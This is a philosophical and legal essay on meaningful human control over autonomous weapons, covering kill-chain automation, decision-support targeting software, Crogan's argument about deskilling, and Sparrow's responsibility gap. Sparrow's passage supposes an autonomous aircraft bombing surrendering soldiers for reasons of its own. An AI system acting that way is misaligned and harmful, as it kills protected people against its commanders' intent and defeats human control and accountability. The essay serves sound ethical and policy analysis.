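# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and the delegation of judgement, responsibility and care to machines

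## Autonomous weapons and the idea of meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses this definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon, usually after deciding where and for how long it will operate. Its sensors then measure signals such as heat, movement, shape or radio emissions, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a stored description of a kind of target. The main consequence, as the ICRC explains, is that the person who activates the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object or person it will strike, or exactly when and where.

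The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle over an area until they detect a target to dive on), the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and the active protection systems that do the same for armoured vehicles. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly limited such weapons to narrow uses. They aim them at missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and an operator almost always watches in real time and can intervene. The ICRC is more worried about the trend towards swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets.

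Governments took a long time to agree even on a definition. The British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a machine that could understand "higher level intent and direction", which no existing weapon can do. The US Department of Defense asked only whether a weapon could select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, a test that even a landmine arguably passes. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a definition at talks in Geneva, as AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Their definition is much closer to the American one. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by calling its autonomous mode secondary. The ICRC had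 already called the draft definition "workable and principled" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

### One attack, step by step

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Manuals divide it in different ways. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, gives one version for fast-moving targets: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. A simpler version has five steps: find, identify, decide, attack and assess. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that destroys air-defence radars, shows how many of these steps a machine can take over.

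A crew can launch a Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. The munition circles, for up to nine hours in a newer model, and searches for radar emissions on its own. It identifies what it finds by comparing each signal with a library of hostile radar signatures. People built that library and set how close a match has to be.

People decide beforehand that active hostile radars are lawful targets, and the Harpy then determines that a particular emitter is currently one of them and selects it for attack. Sari calls the machine's part individuation. It matters because, in his example, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not tell anyone whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The Harpy attacks by diving on the radar, and breaks off if the radar stops emitting. Assessment is the only step it does not perform, because it is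 destroyed in the attack. People have to assess the result with other sensors, perhaps with the help of software.

Other weapons do a larger share of the targeting. Sari also examines the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. In one mode, it learns the visual features of a type of target before the strike and then searches for them in its camera images. It uses visual resemblance as a substitute for the facts that make something a lawful target.

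Lawyers disagree about whether any of this amounts to a machine "deciding". The ICRC holds that the decision to attack always belongs to the human who launches the weapon, and that this person must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make throughout its area and period of operation. Sari replies that at launch there is no particular target to judge yet, so part of the legal duty to verify a target can only arise later, when only the machine can carry it out.

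### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officers describe a person's place in the kill chain by their relation to a "loop". A person is in the loop when they must approve each attack, as with the Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that British forces flew over Afghanistan. The British government told Parliament in 2012 that all use of the Reaper's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. The campaign group Article 36 reprinted the statement in *Killer Robots* (2013).

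A person is "on the loop" when they watch the weapon and can stop it. American warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, give it as an example of supervised autonomy.

A person is out of the loop when they cannot intervene at all. Mines are the oldest example, and the Harpy, when left to find targets on its own, is a more sophisticated one. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the Harpy to illustrate control that ends at launch, after commanders have set limits on the weapon's target types, operating time and area. They object to relying on these limits because civilians may enter the area once the weapon is in the air.

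These labels are coarse. The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a finer scale, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt with slight changes:

| Level | Who does what | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | In the loop |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | In the loop |
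| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can abort | On the loop |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within limits that people set beforehand | Out of the loop |

"In the loop" covers both choosing a target and approving one that a machine has chosen, which are very different jobs. The labels also describe how a weapon is operated more than the weapon itself. The British Brimstone missile, for instance, finds its own targets in only one of its modes.

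### Software that proposes targets

At levels 2 and 3, the machine may be a decision-support system rather than a weapon. This is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare these systems with autonomous weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An autonomous weapon acts only while forces are carrying out a mission. Decision-support software can also be used earlier, when forces draw up target lists, to filter intelligence, forecast enemy movements or recommend a course of action.

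An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier can strike it immediately, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software harms nobody unless a person acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on whether the person really checks the identification. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice or the absence of a warning over other available evidence, can reduce the human to a passive approver.

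In practice, the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons can be unclear. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a 2026 paper on military uses of the technology, discusses "last mile targeting", in which software takes over the end of an attack, for example when the weapon loses its connection to the operator. By the ICRC's definition, a drone that only locks on to a vehicle its operator has chosen is not an autonomous weapon, but it is one if the connection drops and the software picks out a different vehicle. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks drew much the same line, saying that attackers have chosen their targets if they have singled out a particular enemy formation, but have left the choice to the machine if they have named only a category and the system finds its own targets within it.

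For a decade, diplomats mostly discussed autonomous weapons rather than this software. That has changed since 2023, as SIPRI recounts in its 2026 yearbook, largely because of reports from Gaza and Ukraine.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 introduced the phrase in April 2013, in the same paper that reprinted the statement on the Reaper. The paper was about a gap in British policy. A defence minister had just assured the House of Lords that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors alone, and as lawful if the controlling system could properly apply the rules of war. Article 36 pointed out that some human sets the parameters of every mission, so promising only "human control" rules out almost nothing. It asked for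 *meaningful* human control over each individual attack, meaning that people should keep enough knowledge, time and power for the attack to count as their own decision.

A few months later, the group's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gave diplomats the example of a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but has no meaningful control. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) later based the idea of meaningful human control on the premises that people broadly reject the use of force by a machine under no human control, and that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding, does not exercise that control.

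The phrase caught on quickly. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which credits Article 36 with coining it, records in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that many states welcomed it at a Geneva meeting in May 2014. According to UNIDIR, this was partly because officials with no technical training could use the phrase, and partly because it fitted existing law, which already assigns responsibility for attacks to people. It also let governments negotiate without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy. A government that reserved the word for machines with human-like understanding and one that applied it to mines could still discuss what a person ought to know and do before an attack. Because the requirement applied to people, negotiators also didn't have to predict what the technology would look like in ten years.

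The idea of meaningful human control has since spread beyond weapons to self-driving cars and medical software, among other things. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) at one point credits it to Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The two philosophers gave the idea a theory of moral responsibility in 2018, but Article 36 had put it into circulation five years earlier.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre objected in Just Security that the phrase "meaningful human control" at best shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means, and asked what it adds to the laws of war, which already govern every weapon. It was also unclear what people were supposed to control. Article 36 had said individual attacks, but UNIDIR found others applying the phrase to whole weapon systems or to particular functions. In 2016, Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* described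 a principle with immense support and no agreed content. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock that followed. For some, he writes, meaningful control requires a hand on the trigger, while for others an engineer exercises a share of it by writing targeting code before the weapon reaches a battlefield. He would prefer "mindful" control, which depends on whether the operator was actually attentive and deliberate.

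Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always meant "meaningful human control" to structure the debate, not settle it. UNIDIR made the related point that treaties prohibit "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. This defence was reasonable early in the talks but is weaker now, because a standard that both the person who pulls the trigger and the programmer can claim to meet does not help governments decide which weapons to give up. Several writers have therefore proposed stricter tests.

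### What people hand over, and how to judge it

Critics of autonomous weapons speak of people delegating four things to machines: perception, judgement, responsibility and care. People delegate perception when a sensor and a stored profile, rather than a person, establish what is there. They delegate judgement when the machine's output settles whether an object is a lawful target, or whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians nearby. Responsibility is lost when harm follows that someone ought to answer for but no one fairly can, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout their operations, and people delegate this care when they leave it to the weapon to keep watching for civilians.

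Some philosophers use the word "technics" for tools and techniques understood as part of what makes life human. In their view, people and their tools shape each other, and a machine that perceives and judges in a person's place may disrupt this relationship.

The other, more practical question is whether people can meaningfully supervise weapons that act at machine speed. UNIDIR was already asking in 2014 how people could keep control in a fight between equally advanced opponents whose machines act faster than anyone can follow. Amoroso and Tamburrini foresee an operator who perfunctorily supervises choices made at superhuman speed, while everyone maintains the illusion that a human is in control.

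The question about tools depends mostly on philosophical argument, since someone must first work out what would count as damage. Experiments can then test part of the claim, such as whether people lose a skill once a machine does the task for them. The question about speed is easier to test. Timing calculations compare the time an incoming threat allows with the time a person needs. They can show that supervision is impossible in a given case, but not that an operator with enough time will use it well. Experiments on people who supervise machines give better evidence of that, though the volunteers know that nobody will die. Accident inquiries deal with trained crews and real deaths, but they are few and examine only cases where something went wrong. Wartime records cover far more attacks, but many concern decision-support systems and rest on leaks or official statements that outsiders cannot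 easily check. The texts of rules establish what governments have promised, which helps when asking whether an operator with a few seconds and a screen could keep those promises.

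## The argument that automated killing upsets the balance between people and their tools

Much of the case against autonomous weapons concerns the people they might wrongly kill. Patrick Crogan, a media theorist at the University of the West of England, is as worried about the societies that would use them. In *Visions of Swarming Robots*, he argues that people stay in charge of their tools only by occasionally stopping to reconsider how they use them. He thinks armed forces will lose the ability to do this if they leave it to machines to identify and kill enemies. Crogan had worked out much of the argument in two 2014 talks, *The Decomposition of Autonomy* and *Drones and Global Technicity*.

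### Tools as part of being human

Crogan bases the argument on a theory about tools from two French thinkers. The prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan argued in *Gesture and Speech* that the human body suits no particular way of life, and that tools make up for this. A roof gives people a tortoise's protection and pliers give them a crab's grip, but people, unlike the animals, can leave the roof or put the pliers down. Leroi-Gourhan used the word exteriorisation for this transfer of human functions into tools. Early humans transferred biting and scratching to flaked stone, and their descendants transferred strength to oxen and memory to books. From some point on, human groups changed more through what they made and passed on than through their genes.

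The philosopher Bernard Stiegler went further, arguing that if people have always had tools, no complete human being existed before tools did. Crogan explains in *The Decomposition of Autonomy* that Stiegler thought people have no fixed essence and saw tools as a kind of memory outside the body. A flint blade preserves the movements of the person who made it, so someone who never met the maker can learn to make another. Each generation grows up among inherited tools, which shape what it can think of doing, and adds its own.

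Stiegler explained how people steer by adapting Aristotle's distinction between the plant's soul, which feeds and reproduces, the animal's, which perceives and responds, and the human's, which reasons. He treated these less as ranks of creature than as modes that one person moves between. People can always reason, but they do so only now and then, and otherwise rely on automatisms such as a mother tongue, good manners or military drill. He did not regard this as a failing, since nobody could deliberate over every word. A way of life keeps its vitality as long as somebody can sometimes stop, ask whether a habit still makes sense, and change it.

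For Stiegler, every tool is a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both a remedy and a poison. The classic example, from Plato, is writing, which preserves knowledge but also lets people stop exercising their memories. Because the same tool can help or harm, people have to take care in how they live with it, by learning what it does to them and building habits, schools and laws that bring out the good in it. Care in this sense is much broader than the legal duty to spare civilians. Crogan describes a choice between adopting a technology, which means working out what it changes and shaping its use, and merely adapting to it, as an animal adapts to a change in its surroundings.

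### The argument in steps

Crogan does not set out his premises one by one, but they seem to be these:

1. People have no fixed nature apart from their tools, so new tools can change what people are able to think and do.
2. People live mostly by routine, and they steer by occasionally reflecting on a routine and revising it.
3. They can revise a routine only if they keep the skill to judge it and have the time to do so.
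4. Armed forces that delegate identification and killing to machines lose both the skill and the time.
5. The routines then continue unrevised, and people follow a course that they used to be able to redirect.

The loss of skill is the part Crogan explains best. Armed forces learn by fighting and then analysing what happened. If robots conduct most engagements, people have less experience to learn from, and Crogan expects them to lose the subtlest abilities, such as telling an enemy from a bystander, knowing whom to believe, and judging what the rules of engagement allow in an unusual situation. In the 2014 talks he uses Stiegler's term for deskilling, "proletarianization", which recalls the craftsmen whose skill passed into factory machinery. He applies it to governments as well as soldiers because he thinks governments are losing the skill of fitting military force to political ends.

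If machines fight faster than people can follow, people have no time for second thoughts.

Crogan thinks it becomes harder to change direction once money, research and procedure have settled around one way of doing things, but he does not predict that automated war is inevitable. He draws on Stiegler's distinction between "fixing" the course of a technology and "determining" it, and compares fixing to a clamp holding a piece of wood so that someone can work on it.

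### Signature targets and kill boxes

The talks take most of their examples from American drone operations in Afghanistan, Pakistan and elsewhere, and rely heavily on *Drone Theory* by the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou. In "pattern-of-life" analysis, software combines drone video with records of where people go, whom they meet and whom they phone. It compares each person's behaviour with what is normal for civilians in the area and flags those who differ. A flagged person could end up on a list of proposed targets that the Pentagon, and ultimately the president, considered. Some became "signature" targets, whom American forces attacked for their pattern of behaviour without knowing their names.

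Chamayou found that the US Army had licensed a version of the software that the sports channel ESPN used to analyse football games. The software could collect every clip of one player from a huge archive, which also made it useful for reconstructing a suspected insurgent's past movements. Crogan complains that deciding who the enemy is used to require judgement, but that much of it had become a routine search for deviations from an average. He mentions an alleged case in northern Afghanistan in which a joint operation relying on phone tracking killed an election campaign team.

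The example supports only part of the argument. It suggests that people can come to treat a statistical oddity as a hostile act. But officials reviewing a list in Washington have more time than a ship's crew under missile attack, and people still approved and carried out these strikes. Pattern-of-life analysis is also decision-support software, so by itself the example is weak evidence about weapons that attack on their own.

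Crogan's other main example is the kill box, which the US military now calls a "joint fire area". It is a block of space where commanders coordinate attacks for a limited time. They can open, activate, freeze and close it, and size it to fit the target. In principle they can place one anywhere in the world. Chamayou traces the idea to a 1996 US Air Force report that imagined unmanned aircraft in zones of "autonomous operation". Crogan believes the kill box has helped turn the battlefield from a place with borders into something that can appear over any village.

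The geographer Derek Gregory, who traces the procedure back to "target boxes" in the Vietnam War, thinks Chamayou overstates its importance. In *Drones and Global Technicity*, Crogan answers that a military's values are most concrete in the procedures its members learn to carry out automatically. That is plausible, but it does not show that people have lost control of the procedure, since a commander still has to decide to open the box.

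The talks come closest to showing a tool determining strategy in their discussion of counterinsurgency. David Kilcullen, who advised the American general David Petraeus in Iraq, argued that counterinsurgency depends on winning over the local population, and that drone strikes undermine this. Chamayou describes the result as an endless spiral in which strikes create recruits for extremist groups, and the new recruits become the reason for more strikes. An available and effective tactic had displaced the strategy it was meant to serve. However, human crews flew those drones and fired their missiles. If the spiral was real, it arose without any delegation of the decision to kill, so the cause may have been a cheap and apparently safe way of attacking people rather than automation.

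Neither talk reaches the subject of autonomous weapons. The notes for both end with a heading on the future of lethal autonomous robots and the words "to be done".

### The swarm report

*Visions of Swarming Robots* fills that gap with a critique of *The Coming Swarm*, a 2014 report by Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre recommends that American forces move from controlling each robot directly to commanding the mission. Large numbers of cheap robots would manoeuvre and carry out tasks on their own, coordinating with one another much faster than human troops can. The people in charge would use "common sense" to restrain a swarm that behaved in unwanted ways.

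Crogan calls this vision a kind of "voluntary stupidity", meaning a choice to leave out what the author could have thought about. In a conference talk on the report, Scharre showed animations of robot boats swarming enemy vessels and robot vehicles clearing the way for troops. Crogan points out that they show ships and tanks as tokens on a simplified map, with no villages, farmers or buses on the way to a wedding. He says the report has no substantial discussion of how a swarm would tell combatants from civilians. It also leaves out the debate among military strategists over whether drones help or hinder counterinsurgency.

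Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, offer a reason to study a think tank's slides closely. They argue that people fill the gaps in their knowledge of autonomous weapons with imagined futures, which influence investment and policy well before the weapons exist. An animation without civilians may therefore affect what engineers later build. But Crogan needs to establish what soldiers will be able to judge once they have a swarm, and the animation is weak evidence of that.

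Scharre answers part of the criticism well, and Crogan quotes the answer. The report warns that autonomous systems could interact unpredictably and start "flash wars" too fast for policymakers to respond. Scharre therefore wants people to stay in the loop for the most critical decisions, particularly on the use of force. Crogan asks how the supervisors would know what was happening in time to decide anything.

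That is the right question, and the passage he quotes does not answer it. But the passage does make it hard to accept Crogan's presentation of the report as a plain proposal to hand killing over to machines. Both men want people to make the important decisions, but they disagree about whether people could do so while supervising a swarm. That depends on how quickly events unfold and how much the supervisors can see, so the philosophy of tools does not settle it.

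### Machines that see, and screens that suggest

Other writers explain in more detail how delegation might weaken judgement. Crogan was influenced by Paul Virilio, a French theorist of speed and war who was writing about the automation of perception in the 1980s. *Vision Machine* (Armitage, 2026) explains that Virilio used the term "vision machine" for a camera joined to a computer that interprets what the camera records. People never see many of these images, because one machine makes them for another to analyse. For example, nobody has to look at the images that the SPICE-250 bomb searches.

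Virilio thought that speed was also damaging politics. Discussion and agreement take time, and each faster weapon or means of communication leaves less of it. Kellner, in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, finds this "excessively one-sided". In his view, Virilio concentrated so much on war that he came to distrust technology in general, and missed what computers and new media could do for democracy. Kellner still considers the writing on war among the most valuable parts of Virilio's work, so his criticism has limited bearing on the argument about weapons.

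A version of it does apply to Crogan. If every tool can be a remedy as well as a poison, a fair assessment of autonomous weapons should consider both. A gun that stops a missile from hitting a crowded ship is an obvious candidate for a remedy. Crogan allows that the technology could have better uses, but says very little about what careful use of these weapons would involve.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz focuses on the operator. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz (2021) rejects the common view that a weapon is a neutral instrument that people can use well or badly. Her examples include ATLAS, a US Army programme for armoured vehicles that aims to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can manually. The software shows the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, without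 deciding who is hostile. The operator still makes a choice, but the software has already directed the operator's attention.

Schwarz thinks three things then get in the way of moral judgement:

- **Habits of thought.** People who work with fast computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, which ignores doubt and missing evidence, and they trust what the computer tells them.
- **Lack of knowledge.** Operators who receive a dubious order from a commander usually know something about that person's background and prejudices. They know much less about the data behind a machine's recommendation.
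- **Lack of time.** The system works faster than people can deliberate, and its recommendations create a sense of urgency.

Schwarz compares this with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. In their account, people are morally responsible only if they understand themselves as moral agents, have a reasonable idea of what may follow from their actions, and decide by a process that is their own. Schwarz doubts that the operator of an AI-enabled weapon can meet these conditions. She still finds "meaningful human control" useful as a legal concept, because it can preserve a minimum of human involvement.

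Schwarz explains better than Crogan how people might lose the ability to reflect, since researchers could look for each obstacle she describes. Her evidence varies in quality. Researchers have long studied automation bias, but the 2017 study she cites to show that military personnel attribute a "mind" to autonomous weapons is a master's thesis. She concedes that training and experience might overcome these habits of thought, but doubts whether operators can ever become familiar enough with software that engineers keep updating. An air force could test this by comparing how well its crews predict a system's behaviour before and after an update.

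### Autonomy as a property of the whole arrangement

If the screen shapes the choice, it may be a mistake to ask whether the person or the machine is "really" in control, as the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the technology scholar Jutta Weber have argued for years. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, told the weapons talks in Geneva that autonomy is best understood as "a capacity enabled by particular configurations of people and technologies". The crew of a Phalanx gun has more or less control depending on their training, what their displays show and how many missiles are coming. The useful question is how much room a given arrangement leaves people to take responsibility.

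Suchman saw a difference between people and machines. Soldiers following a rule have to work out what it requires in situations its writers could not foresee. Designers of a machine, she argued, must specify in advance the conditions under which it should act. The contrast was sharper in 2016 than it is today, when trained models can follow loosely worded instructions in situations nobody listed for them. But her description of machines still fits the Harpy and other weapons that attack whatever matches a stored profile.

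Weber and Suchman (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, also reject the idea that military automation is an inevitable advance that the rest of society can only watch. They see it as the result of particular practices, in which people can and should intervene. This supports Crogan's view that tools and people form a single system that somebody needs to think about as a whole. But it also weakens his argument, because if people are still producing the trend through their own choices, such as what to fund, then machines do not yet determine it and people can change it.

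In a later chapter, *Il/legal War*, Suchman (2025) widens the idea of control from the weapon to the war. Her example is Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ. In 2003 Gun leaked a memo in which an American intelligence official asked for help spying on United Nations delegates, to gain support for invading Iraq. The invasion went ahead despite the leak and enormous public protests. Prosecutors charged Gun but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to challenge the legality of the war in court. Suchman concludes that meaningful control has to include democratic control over going to war, and perhaps the power to refuse to use any weapon in an illegal war.

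This fits Stiegler's view that societies reflect as well as individuals. But it stretches the term "meaningful human control" a long way, since by Suchman's standard the invasion of Iraq lacked such control whatever weapons the soldiers carried. A government could fully accept that standard and still not know whether to ban a particular weapon, such as the Harpy.

### The reply that the decision is still human

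The most direct objection to Crogan is that autonomous weapons do not take decisions away from people. *Autonomous control is human control*, a guest post on an ICRC blog that does not represent the organisation's position, makes this argument. People write the software that runs an autonomous weapon, so unless the weapon malfunctions, whatever it does follows a process that people defined. On this view, armed forces are choosing between a decision that somebody makes during the attack and one that somebody specified earlier. The post accepts that the decision may become "broader, more policy-like".

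In the comments, a reader asked how this could be true of a weapon that learns. The author replied that developers would have to limit in advance what it could learn, and admitted that some questions remained open, such as whether lawyers should review each new behaviour or the learning process itself.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) has since strengthened the argument. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, he distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, to which a person surrenders the decision. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. Nobody supervises the attack, but the commander has thought about what could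 go wrong and dealt with it. Following Sean Welsh, Wood says that people should be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but need not be in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them.

If Wood is right, delegation moves reflection from the battlefield to the planning stage, where there is usually more time for it. This is a serious problem for Crogan's argument, which assumes that people who cannot intervene during an attack cannot reflect on it properly.

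Crogan could reply that commanders can plan only for the possibilities they think of, and can use what goes wrong only to improve the next attack. Another possible reply is that knowing where a weapon is likely to fail is a skill. Wood insists that commanders must be competent, but those who have only ever sent machines to fight may be worse at imagining what happens on the ground. Wood acknowledges that his argument assumes governments act in good faith and excludes weapons that go on learning in the field.

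Limits of place and time are among Wood's main ways of keeping a weapon under control, and a kill box consists of those limits. Crogan, however, sees the kill box as a sign that control is slipping away. One way to judge between them would be to find out whether commanders draw the next box differently after a bad strike. If they do, the procedure is serving their judgement, but if they go on opening boxes of the same kind, Crogan has a point.

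Wood largely agrees with the critics, however, about decision-support software. He warns that people who defer to a machine's recommendations become "meat-robots pressing buttons", even when they formally make every choice. He therefore thinks such software may endanger human agency more than autonomous weapons do. Pattern-of-life analysis is software of this kind, so Wood's objection weakens Crogan's case about killing more than his case about identifying the enemy.

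### What people would lose

Crogan denies that there was ever a purely human intelligence for machines to displace. He discusses Shane Riza, an American fighter pilot who opposes the trend towards automated warfare but describes flying an aircraft that is already semi-automated. Crogan agrees that the boundary between pilot and machine is blurred, and says this makes it more important to compare different arrangements of people and machines.

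The best answer is in one of Crogan's footnotes. Philosophers who write about war often discuss the soldier who has an enemy in his sights, sees that the man is washing or relieving himself, and does not shoot, although the law permits it. Chamayou thinks that such a soldier is asking "What will I become?" rather than what duty requires. Stiegler would say that the soldier has "dis-automatised" himself, meaning he has interrupted a routine that his training had made automatic. Crogan objects that Scharre's comparison between a combat squad and a wolf pack leaves out this capacity to interrupt a routine.

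People would lose the chance that somebody in the chain stops. This claim is more precise than saying that automated killing upsets a balance, and it does not depend on any belief about human essence. The loss may be small in many cases. Artillery crews usually cannot see the people they are shelling, and no operator is present when a mine explodes. Crogan does not estimate how often soldiers hold their fire in this way. A full accounting would also have to include soldiers who disobey orders by killing people they were told to spare.

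These older weapons show where the theory is weakest. In *The Decomposition of Autonomy*, Crogan says that Western powers are pursuing automated warfare "beyond its measure", but he never says what the measure is. Missile guidance, navigation computers and radar all moved human functions into machines. The theory does not explain why those changes were tolerable and the next one would not be, or whether the Phalanx is tolerable. It can suggest good questions about a particular weapon, such as who could stop it and what they would need to notice first, but it gives governments no way to decide which weapons to give up.

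### What evidence could count against the argument

The argument does not need the premise that people have no nature apart from their tools, which no experiment could test. Someone who believes in a fixed human nature can still worry that soldiers will lose the skill and the time to question what they are doing.

Reflection needs skill and time, but it can be done by people other than those who fight. Investigators can spend years studying an attack that lasted seconds, and their findings can change how the whole force operates. The premise is therefore strongest for errors that nobody could correct afterwards, such as starting a war.

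Whether delegation destroys skill is an empirical question, and Crogan offers no measurements. He acknowledges that forces would gain new skills as well as lose old ones. His argument would be weaker if crews who had worked with automated weapons for years could judge doubtful targets as well as crews who had not, or if regular exercises were enough to maintain the skill.

The claim about time is too general. A Harpy can circle for hours, which would be long enough for someone to reconsider. Nobody decides whether it should attack a particular radar, but designers could change that by adding a data link and an operator. Delegation leaves no time to reconsider only where the fighting itself is too fast, as it might be between two swarms.

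Suchman gives a counterexample to the claim that people lose the power to redirect their tools. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He argued that engineers could check that its software met its specification, but could not make sure that it would work in a real attack without repeated trials in realistic conditions. According to Suchman, the United States eventually abandoned the project partly for this reason.

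Crogan could say that this is consistent with his view, because he claims only that technology fixes a course, not that it determines one. But then almost any outcome is consistent with his view. To be testable, the argument would need to make a prediction that could prove false, for example that armed forces with automated targeting will revise their rules less often after killing civilians by mistake than forces without it.

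## Responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does, and the conditions for meaningful control

A force that has killed civilians by mistake is more likely to change its rules if somebody has to answer for the deaths. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in general. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) showed what this gap would mean in war, arguing that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by some autonomous weapons. Meaningful human control is the best-known proposal for closing this gap.

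### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an unmanned aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It acts for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or to avenge other robots, and not because it has malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom the authorities should try when the aircraft made the decision.

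Sparrow starts from the premise that in a just war, somebody must be able to take responsibility for each death. He calls this the least that soldiers owe their enemies, because to kill people without anyone answering for it is to treat them "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why, and nobody can enforce a rule against attacking civilians without knowing whose actions it governs. Sparrow allows for accidents in which no one is to blame, but he objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

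The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepts the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom nobody holds responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

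Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts the comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what it does. The more autonomous the weapon, the greater the risk of punishing officers for decisions they did not control.

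Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible either, because holding someone responsible requires being able to punish them, and punishment must make the offender suffer. Grieving relatives would not accept a robot's need for maintenance as sufficient suffering. A machine that could suffer in a way that moved people to pity would be a moral person, and its owners would have to care about its death as they would about a soldier's. That would defeat the purpose of sending it in a soldier's place.

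Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders do not control but understand too little to deserve punishment. An army can still hold the officer responsible, but that is unfair to the officer, and holding no one responsible is unfair to the victims. He concludes that it would be unethical to use the weapons.

Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. But Sparrow expected armed forces to drop the requirement, because fighting would become too fast for human approval and enemies would attack the communication links. He also noticed that some of the problem remains even with a person in the loop. His example is a fighter pilot who relies on software to turn radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for what follows.

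Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often assume. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray, so the argument does not excuse an officer who launches a Harpy. It applies only to a machine that acts on ends of its own but cannot be held responsible for them, and Sparrow admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" do otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious". If "autonomous" means only that nobody can predict exactly what the weapon will do, the officer is responsible, as with artillery. A stronger meaning would limit the argument to machines that armed forces may never build. A weapon that recognises targets with a trained neural network falls somewhere in between, because it has no ends of its own but its designers cannot list in advance everything it might mistake for a tank.

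### Taking a risk, and answering for it together

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) replies that unpredictability does not excuse anyone who knew about it. If politicians and commanders deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, may kill the wrong people, they are morally responsible when it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility.

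This is convincing when somebody has been reckless, but less satisfying when everyone has been careful. Suppose a weapon misidentifies one target in a thousand, its testers measured the rate honestly, and a commander reasonably judges the risk worth taking. If the weapon then hits a school bus, the commander is responsible for taking the risk but may have done nothing wrong. Miller can accept this because he distinguishes responsibility from blame. The commander still owes the relatives an explanation, which gives Sparrow part of what he asks for. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks every wrongful killing must have a culprit, but wars fought with rifles and shells also include deaths for which nobody is to blame.

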